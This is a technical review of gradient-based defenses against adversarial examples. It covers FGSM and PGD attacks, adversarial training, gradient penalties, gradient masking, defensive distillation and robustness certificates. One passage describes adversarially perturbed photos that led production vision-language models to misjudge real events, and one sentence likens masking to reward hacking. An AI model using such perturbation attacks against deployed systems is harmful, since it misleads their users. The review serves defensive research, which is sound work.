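# Gradient-based defenses against adversarial examples: the evidence that they fall short

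## Adversarial examples, input gradients and the defenses built on them

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Typically the input is a photograph and the change is too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network and every image they tried, they found a barely visible change that produced an error. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labeled a whole set of altered pictures "ostrich". Researchers were already fooling spam filters with doctored e-mails in 2004, as Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) recount in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*.

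The efficient way to find such a change is to follow the gradient, a set of derivatives that measures how the classifier's error responds to each part of the input. Many defenders therefore targeted the gradient. Some trained classifiers with small gradients, while others built classifiers whose gradients an attacker cannot compute or cannot use. Both approaches did well in early tests. Later work has lowered many of those results, though not all, for reasons that differ between the two approaches.

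### Budgets, distances and attackers

The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a stated distance. Digital images store each color value of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. Under a common budget, the attacker may change every value by at most 8, which is 8/255, or about 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of the research uses this budget on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, so the classifier receives it as 3,072 numbers.

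Three distances recur in work on adversarial examples. The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number, and the 8/255 budget is a limit of this type. The l2 distance is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The Hamming distance, which image papers often write as l0, counts how many numbers differ, regardless of the size of each change. These distances can rank the same two changes in opposite orders, so a claim of robustness means little unless it states which distance it uses. For example, an attacker who shifts all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 has moved 0.031 in l-infinity, about 1.74 in l2 and 3,072 in Hamming distance. An attacker who changes one color value from 0 to 1 has moved exactly 1 in each. The second change is about thirty times the l-infinity budget but smaller than the first in both l2 and Hamming distance.

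All of these distances are proxies for whether two inputs look the same to a person. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an input that is a small distance from the original and is given the wrong label, as most of the field does. In a conference talk on the same work, Athalye and colleagues conceded that this definition is incomplete. They considered the broader definition, any input crafted to fool a network, to be correct but hard to formalize.

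Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation budget. It can overstate true robustness but not understate it, because an attack may miss an adversarial example that exists near an image. Most disputes over gradient-based defenses are about whether the reported robust accuracy is too high for this reason.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model and the defense. If the defense draws random numbers when it runs, Athalye and colleagues assume the attacker knows their distribution but not the values drawn. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, or builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and uses them against the target. Substitutes work because adversarial examples transfer. Szegedy and colleagues had noticed that a change computed for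 one network often fools another, even one with a different architecture or different training images. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) used this to attack commercial services. After 800 queries to digit-recognition models hosted by Amazon and Google, each about 92% accurate on clean images, examples made on a substitute fooled them 96.19% and 88.94% of the time. The budget was generous, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale.

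Ten years later the weakness persists in far more capable systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tested six vision-language models then in production, which answer questions about images in text. They altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events, within the 8/255 budget, and asked each model whether the event was real. Claude Opus 4.6 labeled the events fake in 37.5% of trials, GPT 5.4 in 67.5% and Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview in 100%. When shown 90 altered portraits of ten celebrities, four models failed to name the person 84% to 96% of the time. Eight photographs are a small sample, images full of text were harder to attack, and an attentive viewer can sometimes spot the alteration at high resolution. Still, the attacks required no new technique, and Zhang and colleagues expect models to stay vulnerable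 in the near future.

### Following the gradient

A network's loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how badly the network with weights θ does on input x when the correct label is y. Training computes the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed, computes the derivative with respect to the input, called the input gradient ∇ₓL, and changes the input to increase the loss. For a CIFAR-10 image, the input gradient is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each color value. The sign of each number gives the direction to move that color value to increase the loss, and its size gives the rate at which the loss changes.

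Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built the simplest attack on it, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

FGSM moves every color value by the full budget, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. If the loss were linear in the input, no other change within the l-infinity budget could raise it more. Real losses are not linear, so FGSM is an approximation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than optimal.

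Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, to explain why such small changes matter. If the model has n inputs and its weights have average size m, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by εmn. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though each input changes by only ε. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, the shift is about 96 times the average weight, compared with about 0.03 times if the attacker changes only one number. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same problem. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM with a budget of 0.25 fooled a network on 89.4% of images, though the network's ordinary error rate was around 1%.

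Projected gradient descent (PGD) copes with the bending by taking many short steps and recomputing the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is projection, which moves the attack back to the nearest point in the permitted region around the original image whenever a step leaves that region. The attack usually starts at a random point in the region, and a careful evaluator restarts it several times. On CIFAR-10, the strongest version that Mądry and colleagues ran took 20 steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, on the 0-to-255 scale.

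The formulas for FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so dividing every entry of the gradient by a thousand leaves the resulting images exactly the same, unless the computer rounds the entries to zero. Small gradients alone therefore do not stop these attacks. The attacks can fail if the loss rises too little within the budget to change the label, or if the gradient's signs are a poor guide to which changes raise the loss.

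### Adversarial training as a game

The best-known defense leaves the gradient usable and trains against the attack itself. Mądry and colleagues write the aim of such adversarial training as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes that the budget allows, and E is the average over images and labels. The inner maximization is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change to an image that most increases the network's loss. The outer minimization is the trainer's problem of choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss low. In practice, training alternates between the two, running an attack on each batch of images and then updating the weights on the altered images with their correct labels.

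Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM examples, which cut the error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But a one-step attack is a poor solution to the inner problem. Mądry and colleagues found that at large budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples overfit to that narrow set and show no robustness to PGD, so their own method runs PGD during training. PGD may also miss the true maximum, because the loss has many separate peaks. But when they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the peaks it reached had very similar heights, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

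The measured robust accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network depended on the attack. The network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, but at a budget of 8/255 its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore have overstated its robustness by ten points compared with twenty-step PGD. Its clean accuracy was also lower than the 95.2% that the same architecture reaches with ordinary training.

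### Two families of gradient-based defense

Gradient regularization adds a penalty on the size of the input gradient to the training objective. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, minimize

L(θ, x, y) + λ · ‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖²

summed over the training set, where the double bars denote l2 length and λ sets how heavily the penalty weighs. The idea goes back to Drucker and Le Cun, who introduced it in 1992 as "double backpropagation", since training must differentiate a quantity that is already a derivative. The intention is that a slight change to the input should change the loss only slightly. A network trained this way still has an input gradient, and anyone with the weights can compute it.

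The other family of defenses uses gradient masking. Adversarial examples still exist, but the model's gradients do not help to find them. A defense might round the pixel values before classifying them. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps, so its derivative is zero or undefined and the attacker's formula gives no useful result. A defense might instead resize the image at random, so that the gradient from one run is wrong for the next, or pass the image through a chain of computations so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes during backpropagation. Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for cases like these, in which the design causes the masking. Masking can also arise by accident. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes networks that learn to mask their gradients during training, though nothing in their design causes it. The paper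 likens this to reward hacking, in which a system satisfies the measure it is trained on but not the purpose behind it.

Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first, can make a network look robust by masking its gradients. On two of their three datasets, Ross and Doshi-Velez found that FGSM images made against distilled networks were usually identical to the originals, because the gradients had become too small for the computer to represent. The apparent robustness disappeared when they used images made against a different network.

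The literature has often treated the two families as one. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) uses the term "gradient masking" for both distillation and penalties that minimize gradients during training. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) applies it to any defense that makes the gradient useless, including by making it small. This grouping has some basis, because a gradient describes the slope of the loss at only one point. When the slope is low at an image, the loss may be nearly flat across the whole budget, in which case the model is robust around that image, or it may become steep a short distance away. The penalty acts on the slope at the training images, so a network could in principle satisfy it in either way.

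However, evidence against defenses that obfuscate gradients does not automatically count against gradient penalties. Attacks on obfuscated gradients work by repairing what the defense broke. BPDA substitutes a smooth approximation where the derivative is missing, and EOT averages the gradient over the defense's randomness. If a penalty has only made the gradient smaller, there is nothing to repair, and ordinary PGD already runs at full strength. The success of these repairs shows that some defenses had hidden their weaknesses, but only tests on penalized networks can show how much a penalty reduces such weaknesses.

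*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* argues that robustness to tiny changes alone is itself a kind of gradient masking, which an attacker can get around with a substitute model. The evidence comes from digit classifiers adversarially trained with FGSM. When the training budget was 0.15 and the attack budget 0.4, direct attacks succeeded 43.29% of the time and attacks through a substitute 71.25%, even though the direct attacker knew more. With a training budget of 0.3, direct attacks did better than attacks through a substitute, which succeeded only 10.30% of the time. None of these networks had a gradient penalty, so the result is only grounds for suspicion about gradient regularization. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that their penalized networks held up well against FGSM images transferred from other models, which counts against that suspicion because a masked model should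 do badly on such images.

### Two critiques

Much of the case against these defenses comes from two 2018 papers. Athalye and colleagues attacked nine defenses accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, all presented as robust to white-box attacks but without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up. None of the nine was a gradient penalty. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) proved that if data have a property called concentration of measure, then for any classifier with a non-negligible error rate, almost every input is close to one that the classifier gets wrong. The theorem does not depend on gradients or on how the classifier was trained,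 so it covers penalized, masked and adversarially trained classifiers alike. Its practical relevance depends on whether real data are concentrated in this sense, which Mahloujifar and colleagues left to future work for images.

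## Analysis: what a small input gradient guarantees

### The first-order argument

The argument for penalizing the input gradient begins with a straight-line approximation. Write L(x) for the loss on image x, with the weights and the correct label held fixed. If an attacker adds a small change δ, then

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇ₓL(x) · δ

The attacker wants the permitted δ that makes the last term largest. Under a budget ε, its largest value is ε times the dual norm of the gradient, a length that depends on how the budget measures distance. The worst loss within the budget is therefore approximately

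L(x) + ε · ‖∇ₓL(x)‖∗

where ‖ ‖∗ denotes the dual norm. For an l2 budget the dual norm is the ordinary l2 length, and the best change points straight along the gradient. For an l-infinity budget it is the l1 length, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and the best change is the one that FGSM makes. Suppose each of the 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 gradient has size 0.01. The l1 length is then 30.7, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can raise the loss by about 0.96. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel and typically move the loss by only about 0.02.

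Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, turn this estimate into a training objective:

L(x) + (ε/2) · ‖∇ₓL(x)‖∗

They chose the factor of one half to show a link with adversarial training. The average of the loss on a clean image and the loss on its one-step adversarial version equals this expression to first order. When the budget is small, training on a mixture of clean images and FGSM examples therefore amounts to an l1 penalty on the input gradient, and training on l2 attacks amounts to an l2 penalty. Adversarial training and the gradient penalty differ only in the higher-order terms that the approximation drops.

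Double backpropagation, the original l2 penalty, was meant to improve generalization, not to defend against adversarial examples. In *Improving generalization performance in character recognition* (1991), Drucker and Le Cun reasoned that a network should generalize better if small changes to an input don't change its outputs. They repeated this argument in the journal version, *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (1992). The modern version, by Ross and Doshi-Velez, squares the gradient norm, which concentrates the penalty on the images with the largest gradients. Halving a norm of 10 lowers the squared penalty by 75 units, while halving a norm of 0.1 lowers it by 0.0075.

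To test the approximation, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, using gradient penalties, one-step adversarial examples or PGD, each at a range of strengths, and then attacked them all with PGD. The average gradient norm almost determined how often the attack changed a label, regardless of training method. At a given accuracy, networks trained with gradient penalties and with PGD were about equally vulnerable. Penalizing the l1 norm also reduced the l2 norm, so protection against one type of budget carried over to the other. This is good evidence for the penalty, but the attack budget was only 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of 8/255, and a straight-line approximation is most accurate over short distances.

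### Gradients and image size

The same paper explains why input gradients tend to be large. Standard practice draws the initial weights of a neuron with d inputs with a variance of 1/d, so that the scale of its output doesn't depend on d. Each entry of the gradient is then about 1/√d in size, and the l1 norm of the whole gradient is about d × 1/√d, or √d. An attacker who can change every pixel by a fixed amount can therefore change the output more when the image has more pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted that this effect would grow in proportion to d, because they assumed that the average weight stays the same as inputs are added.

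Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the √d rule holds at initialization for a wide class of networks, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The class includes ordinary convolutional networks but not residual networks, which add a layer's input back to its output. Training breaks the proof's assumptions, so they also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighboring pixels, which adds no information but increases √d by up to eight times. The l1 norm still grew in proportion to √d and vulnerability rose with it, while accuracy on clean images stayed the same.

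Strong PGD training flattened this growth, but accuracy began to fall at about the strength where the growth had nearly disappeared. During training, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images, and the gap widened with √d. This matters for gradient penalties because a low gradient norm on the training images is a poor guide to the norm even on other images of the same kind.

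### What the approximation leaves out

For a loss with two continuous derivatives, an exact formula replaces the approximation:

L(x + δ) = L(x) + ∇ₓL(x) · δ + ½ δᵀ H(x + sδ) δ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and s is some number between 0 and 1. The last term, the remainder, depends on the curvature at an unknown point between the original image and the altered one. If the curvature is at most a everywhere within the budget, the remainder can add as much as ½aε² to the loss. With an l2 budget of 0.5 and a curvature of 40, the loss can rise by 5 even if the gradient at the image is zero. Doubling the budget doubles the gradient's contribution but quadruples the remainder's.

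A gradient penalty reduces the middle term at the training images but does not limit a. One could flatten the loss of any vulnerable classifier in a tiny neighborhood of each training image. The penalty would then be zero on the whole training set, but nearly all the adversarial examples would remain, just outside the flattened neighborhoods. In many networks, small gradients at the training images can coexist with nearby adversarial examples even without curvature. Networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, compute their class scores in linear pieces. The slope is constant within a piece and can jump at its edge, so the gradient at an image describes only the piece that contains the image.

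Training need not produce such a network. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues accept that the remainder could dominate at a finite perturbation budget, but they argue from their experiments that the gradient term dominates in practice.

### A bound on the slope everywhere

A guarantee needs a limit on the slope at every point the attacker can reach. A function g has Lipschitz constant K if its value never changes by more than K times the distance moved. When g is differentiable and its domain is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), the smallest such K is the largest gradient norm in the domain, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. A gradient penalty lowers an average over training points, which does not limit this maximum.

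The guarantee follows in two steps. A classifier gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. For each other class j, let gⱼ(x) be the predicted class's score minus the score of class j, and let Kⱼ be the Lipschitz constant of gⱼ. An attacker who moves the input by a distance r can lower gⱼ by at most Kⱼ · r, and the label cannot change while every gⱼ stays positive. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, state the resulting certified radius:

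r = min over j of gⱼ(x) / Kⱼ

No attack can change the label within this distance. If the constants hold only in a ball around x, the certificate is still valid but extends no further than the edge of the ball. If the only available constant is a single K for the whole vector of scores under l2 distance, the radius is the smallest gⱼ(x) divided by √2 · K. The factor √2 appears because the attacker can push one score down and another up at the same time. With a lead of 2 and K = 5, the radius is 0.28.

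A useful K is hard to find. Szegedy and colleagues bounded it by multiplying together each layer's constant, but Weng and colleagues note that this product is often very loose, which makes the certified radius tiny. For standard transformers, no finite K holds over all possible inputs, because the slope of their attention layers grows without limit as the inputs grow. Luo and colleagues describe gradient penalties as acting directly on sensitivity, but often only locally. They contrast these penalties with methods that build the limit into the architecture, which sacrifices some flexibility, or into the training objective. One such objective adds √2 · c · K to every wrong class's score during training, where c is the desired radius, so that the model learns to score the correct class far enough above the others to certify that radius.

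The gradient at the image can contribute to a certificate, provided that a bound on curvature accompanies it. In a follow-up paper, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), the same group derived a radius for twice-differentiable networks:

r = ( −b + √(b² + 2aγ) ) / a

Here γ is the lead over a given class, b is the dual norm of that lead's gradient at the image, and a is the largest curvature in the surrounding ball. As a approaches zero, the radius approaches γ/b, the first-order estimate. If the gradient is zero, the radius is √(2γ/a), so a lead of 1 guarantees a radius of 1 when the curvature is 2, but only 0.1 when the curvature is 200.

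### Large scores and vanishing gradients

A small loss gradient can also have a cause unrelated to robustness. For example, suppose a classifier takes a single number x and assigns one class when x is positive and the other when x is negative. Its score difference is kx, where k is a positive constant. The input x = 0.2 is 0.2 from the boundary whatever the value of k. With the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−kx)), the input gradient has size k / (1 + e^(kx)).

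| k | Score difference at the input | Size of the loss gradient | First-order estimate of the loss at the boundary | True loss at the boundary | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.19 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.69 | 0.2 |
| 1000 | 200 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁸⁵ | 0.69 | 0.2 |

At k = 1 the first-order estimate is nearly perfect. At k = 100 it is wrong by a factor of more than ten million, because the loss is flat at the input and rises only near the boundary. At k = 1000 the gradient is far below the smallest positive number that single-precision arithmetic can store, about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds it to zero. PGD multiplies its step size by the sign of the gradient, so its step is also zero and the input does not change. The certified radius is the same for all three values of k, because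 k multiplies both the score difference and its slope, so it cancels.

An attacker can avoid this problem by using the gradient of the score difference. That gradient is k, which at k = 1000 is large and has the right sign, so any attacker with a budget above 0.2 crosses the boundary. Lowering the loss for the wrong label also works, because that loss is steep where the classifier is confident in the right one. Ross and Doshi-Velez saw this in their distilled networks, whose ordinary FGSM gradients had vanished. When they used targeted FGSM, which lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label, the gradients no longer vanished and the networks were as vulnerable as others.

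In principle, a gradient penalty could reward this kind of scaling. In the example, raising k beyond about 6 lowers both the loss and its gradient without moving the boundary. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also point out that multiplying all the weights by a constant changes a network's loss but not its decisions. However, the penalized networks of Ross and Doshi-Velez did not become this extreme. On MNIST, they assigned small but non-zero probabilities to the classes they did not predict, whereas in the distilled networks those probabilities vanished.

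Defensive distillation is the scaling example applied to a full-sized network. A classifier turns its scores, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides each result by their sum. The defender trains one network, then trains a second on the first one's probabilities. Both train with their logits divided by a large constant T, the temperature, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* describes. The defender then runs the second network at T = 1, which makes its predictions more confident, as *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) explains.

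According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the designers of the defense showed mathematically that the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs shrink in inverse proportion to T. That holds if the logits stay the same as T rises, but training changes them. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) observed that a network whose logits will be divided by T learns to make them about T times larger. On MNIST digits, the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in one distilled at T = 100. At T = 1 the logits are not scaled back down, so T plays the role of k.

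The earlier attack, which alters a few pixels until the network predicts a chosen wrong digit, succeeded on only 0.45% of images against the distilled network. The published version used gradients of the logits, so vanishing gradients did not cause the failure. It failed because it gave equal weight to changes in every logit, including those too low to affect the prediction, and larger logits made this error worse. Using gradients of the probabilities corrected the weighting, but those gradients did vanish. Carlini and Wagner therefore undid the scaling by dividing the logits by T before the softmax, and they simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The revised attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded on 86% against an undefended network, so distillation gave no protection against this attack.

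Ordinary training can produce the same numerical failure without any defense. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot. The task is easy, and the networks became extremely confident. One of them was a ResNet-20, a 20-layer residual network, trained on clearly blank and clearly filled bubbles. When the researchers attacked it with PGD, the gradient at the first step was exactly zero for all 1,000 bubbles tested.

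Tracing the calculation by hand for one marked image showed why its gradient was zero. The network's two logits were 49.2 and −48.6, so the probability of the wrong class was around 10⁻⁴³. This is below the range in which single precision keeps its full accuracy, and the computer rounded it to zero. The predicted probabilities were then exactly 1 and 0, matching the correct label. The loss gradient is proportional to the difference between the probabilities and the label, so it was also zero. For a similar image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1, the wrong class's probability was about 10⁻¹⁶ and the gradient was not zero. Starting from a random point did not reliably help, because the gradient could become zero again after the first step.

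Mahmood and colleagues then ran APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on both the usual loss and the difference between the two logits. A ResNet-20 trained on both clear bubbles and ambiguous marks had a robust accuracy of 30.4% at a budget of 8/255 under the usual loss and 0% under the logit difference. The usual loss still gave an implausible 64.4% at 255/255, where the attacker can repaint the whole image. But the ResNet-20 trained only on clear bubbles kept 100% robust accuracy at 8/255 under both losses, and 92.1% at 32/255 under the logit difference. Its gradients had also vanished, so a zero gradient does not by itself mean an adversarial example is nearby.

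### Estimating the bound from sampled gradients

Since the exact Lipschitz constant is hard to compute, Weng and colleagues estimate it. Their CLEVER score approximates the certified radius around an image. They draw 1,024 random points in a ball around the image, compute the gradient norm of the score difference at each, and keep the largest. After 500 rounds, they fit a distribution with a finite upper limit to the 500 maxima and use that limit as their estimate of the Lipschitz constant. The CLEVER score is the lead divided by this estimate, capped at the radius of the ball. The method needs no attack and runs on large networks.

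Ian Goodfellow argues in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that sampled gradients can all miss the places where the network's output changes steeply. He puts a staircase function in front of a vulnerable network, rounding each input to one of 255 levels per unit. The network behaves almost as before, but its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, which random points almost never hit. CLEVER then gives the network the highest possible score, as if its output were constant. A staircase has no Lipschitz constant, which puts it outside the method's stated scope, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a narrow ramp. Narrowing the ramps increases the true constant and makes a sample less likely to land on a ramp. Numerical rounding can have a similar effect, for example when a unit saturates and its gradient becomes zero, and CLEVER gives no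 warning when this happens.

Weng and colleagues replied that CLEVER works on logits, so a saturated softmax does not affect it, and that random sampling is likely to reach points outside a small masked region around the image. For staircases, they argued that an evaluator who knows the network rounds its inputs can use BPDA, which treats the rounding step as if it passed its input through unchanged. They tested this on a large image classifier, using 100 photographs. Reducing the color depth from 8 bits to 3 lowered the average score for the easiest target class from 0.142 to 0.102, and JPEG compression lowered it to 0.115, so neither form of masking inflated the score.

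This answers the objection when the evaluator knows about the masking and can bypass it. It does not help with steep regions inside the network that nobody has located, and the score is still an estimate of a lower bound, not a guaranteed one. Even in the original experiments of Weng and colleagues on Inception-v3, an image classifier with no defense, an l2 attack aimed at the least likely class found adversarial examples at distances smaller than the score for 25% of images, though usually by a small margin.

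## Training experiments: how much robustness gradient penalties give

A gradient penalty flattens the loss at the training images, but the mathematics does not show how far from those images the loss stays flat. Several groups have tested this by training networks with the penalty and attacking them. Their results range from no robustness to within five percentage points of adversarial training. Much of that spread comes from how strongly they applied the penalty and which networks they used.

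### First tests on small images

When Ross and Doshi-Velez tested double backpropagation in 2017, they knew of no earlier analysis of it as a defense. They trained a small network with two convolutional layers on MNIST, notMNIST (letters in many typefaces) and grayscale SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street). For each dataset, they picked the penalty strength that did best against transferred FGSM images while keeping the network at least 97% as accurate on clean images. They compared the result with defensive distillation and with adversarial training on FGSM images at a budget of 0.3.

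The penalized networks kept the most accuracy against FGSM images made on other models when the perturbation budget was large. Adversarial training sometimes did slightly better at budgets up to 0.3, and on SVHN a network with both defenses did best. Ross and Doshi-Velez acknowledged that the penalized networks seemed vulnerable to white-box attacks, but stressed that the resulting images fooled every other model equally well.

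They tested FGSM, a targeted version of it in single and repeated steps, and an attack that alters a few pixels until the network predicts a chosen digit. For the repeated and few-pixel attacks, they asked 11 people to judge the images instead of measuring accuracy, because the altered digits often looked like the attacker's target. They did not run untargeted PGD or any gradient-free attack. The experiments therefore show resistance to transferred one-step attacks, but they do not measure robust accuracy under a strong attack at a fixed budget.

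In a later test, double backpropagation gave almost no protection against PGD. Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019) used it to train a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 as a baseline for their own method in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*. At a budget of 8/255, the network correctly classified 28.3% of images under FGSM, 0.05% under five-step PGD and none under ten-step PGD. Its clean accuracy was 95.7%, slightly above the 95.0% of the same network with ordinary training. Strong defenses usually lower clean accuracy, so the penalty was probably too weak to do more than improve generalization, its original purpose.

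### Finite differences and the claim to match adversarial training

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, applied a stronger penalty and tested it harder. They began with a condition for robustness that also covers ReLU networks, whose kinks rule out a bound based on the Hessian. Let ℓ(x) be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, so that ℓ is negative while the classifier is right. Let ω(ε) be the most by which ℓ can exceed its straight-line approximation within a distance ε of any image. No change of size ε or less can then fool the network if

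( −ℓ(x) − ω(ε) ) / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖∗ ≥ ε

A small gradient helps only if the correct class has a clear lead and the approximation error ω is small. Nobody can compute ω exactly for a large network, so Finlay and Oberman estimated it from sampled points, much as CLEVER estimates a Lipschitz constant. An estimate doesn't guarantee robustness. For their most strongly penalized CIFAR-10 network, it implied an error rate of at most 55.3% under l-infinity attacks at 8/255, but actual attacks produced an error rate of 58.7%.

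Their practical contribution was a cheaper way to compute the penalty. Double backpropagation is slow in large networks, so Finlay and Oberman instead measured the slope with two evaluations of the training loss:

‖∇L(x)‖² ≈ ( ( L(x + h·d) − L(x) ) / h )²

Here d is the direction of the gradient, scaled to length 1, and h is a small step, which they set to 0.01. One ordinary backward pass finds d. A second, with d held constant, differentiates the right-hand side with respect to the weights. On CIFAR-10 networks this ran about 50% faster than double backpropagation. Because the formula uses the real loss at a second point, it also penalizes upward bending in the loss, though only over the short distance h.

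The CIFAR-10 experiments used a ResNeXt-34, a variant of the residual network, with a penalty on the squared l1 norm for l-infinity attacks. Finlay and Oberman attacked 1,000 images with PGD, an optimization attack by Carlini and Wagner, and two attacks designed to get past masked gradients, one of which uses no gradients at all. For each image they kept the most successful result. Converted from error rates to accuracies, the results were:

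| Training | Hours | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.1 | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 5.2 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 5.2 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% |
| Adversarial, budget 2/255 | 10.8 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% |
| Adversarial, budget 8/255 | 12.1 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% |

The penalty clearly works. It raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 1% to 41%, under attacks that included a gradient-free one, and took less than half the time of adversarial training. The claim that it competes with adversarial training is less convincing. Finlay and Oberman put the difference at about 5%, which matches the gap to the network adversarially trained at 2/255. The network adversarially trained at 8/255 leads by almost 13 points at that budget. The 2/255 network also beat the best penalized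 network on all three accuracy measures, so the penalty's only advantage over it is faster training.

The penalized network was more robust to l2 attacks, with an average distance to the nearest adversarial example of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the network adversarially trained at 8/255. But the adversarially trained network had trained against l-infinity attacks, and it misclassified 16.3% of clean images, compared with 20.3% for the penalized network.

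Finlay and Oberman also trained a ResNet-50 with a gradient penalty on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Training took about 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours for ordinary training. They used a lenient measure of accuracy, counting a prediction as correct if the true class was among the network's top five. The strongest penalty reduced clean accuracy from 93.1% to 89.7% and raised robust accuracy at 2/255 from 9.8% to 47.2%, but robust accuracy at 8/255 was only 4.1%. They lacked the resources to train an adversarial baseline, so the results show that the method scales to ImageNet but not how it compares with adversarial training there.

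### Close to adversarial training on ImageNet

The best evidence for gradient penalties comes from Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They trained a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier, on ImageNet and set it against a leading recipe for adversarial training on the same architecture. Both networks started from the same kind of ordinarily trained checkpoint. The penalized one saw only unaltered images. Its objective was

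0.8 · L(x) + 1.2 · ε · ‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁

with ε set to 4/255 and converted to the network's input scale. This is the l1 version of the objective of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, except that the penalty weighs three times as much relative to the clean loss.

They measured robustness with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced as a minimum test for new defenses. At 4/255, the penalized network had 51.6% robust accuracy and 77.8% clean accuracy, compared with 56.1% and 77.2% for the adversarially trained one. Each batch took 1.85 seconds with the penalty, 37% less than the 2.94 seconds for adversarial training, but ordinary training took only 0.75 seconds. A heavier penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.5% and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

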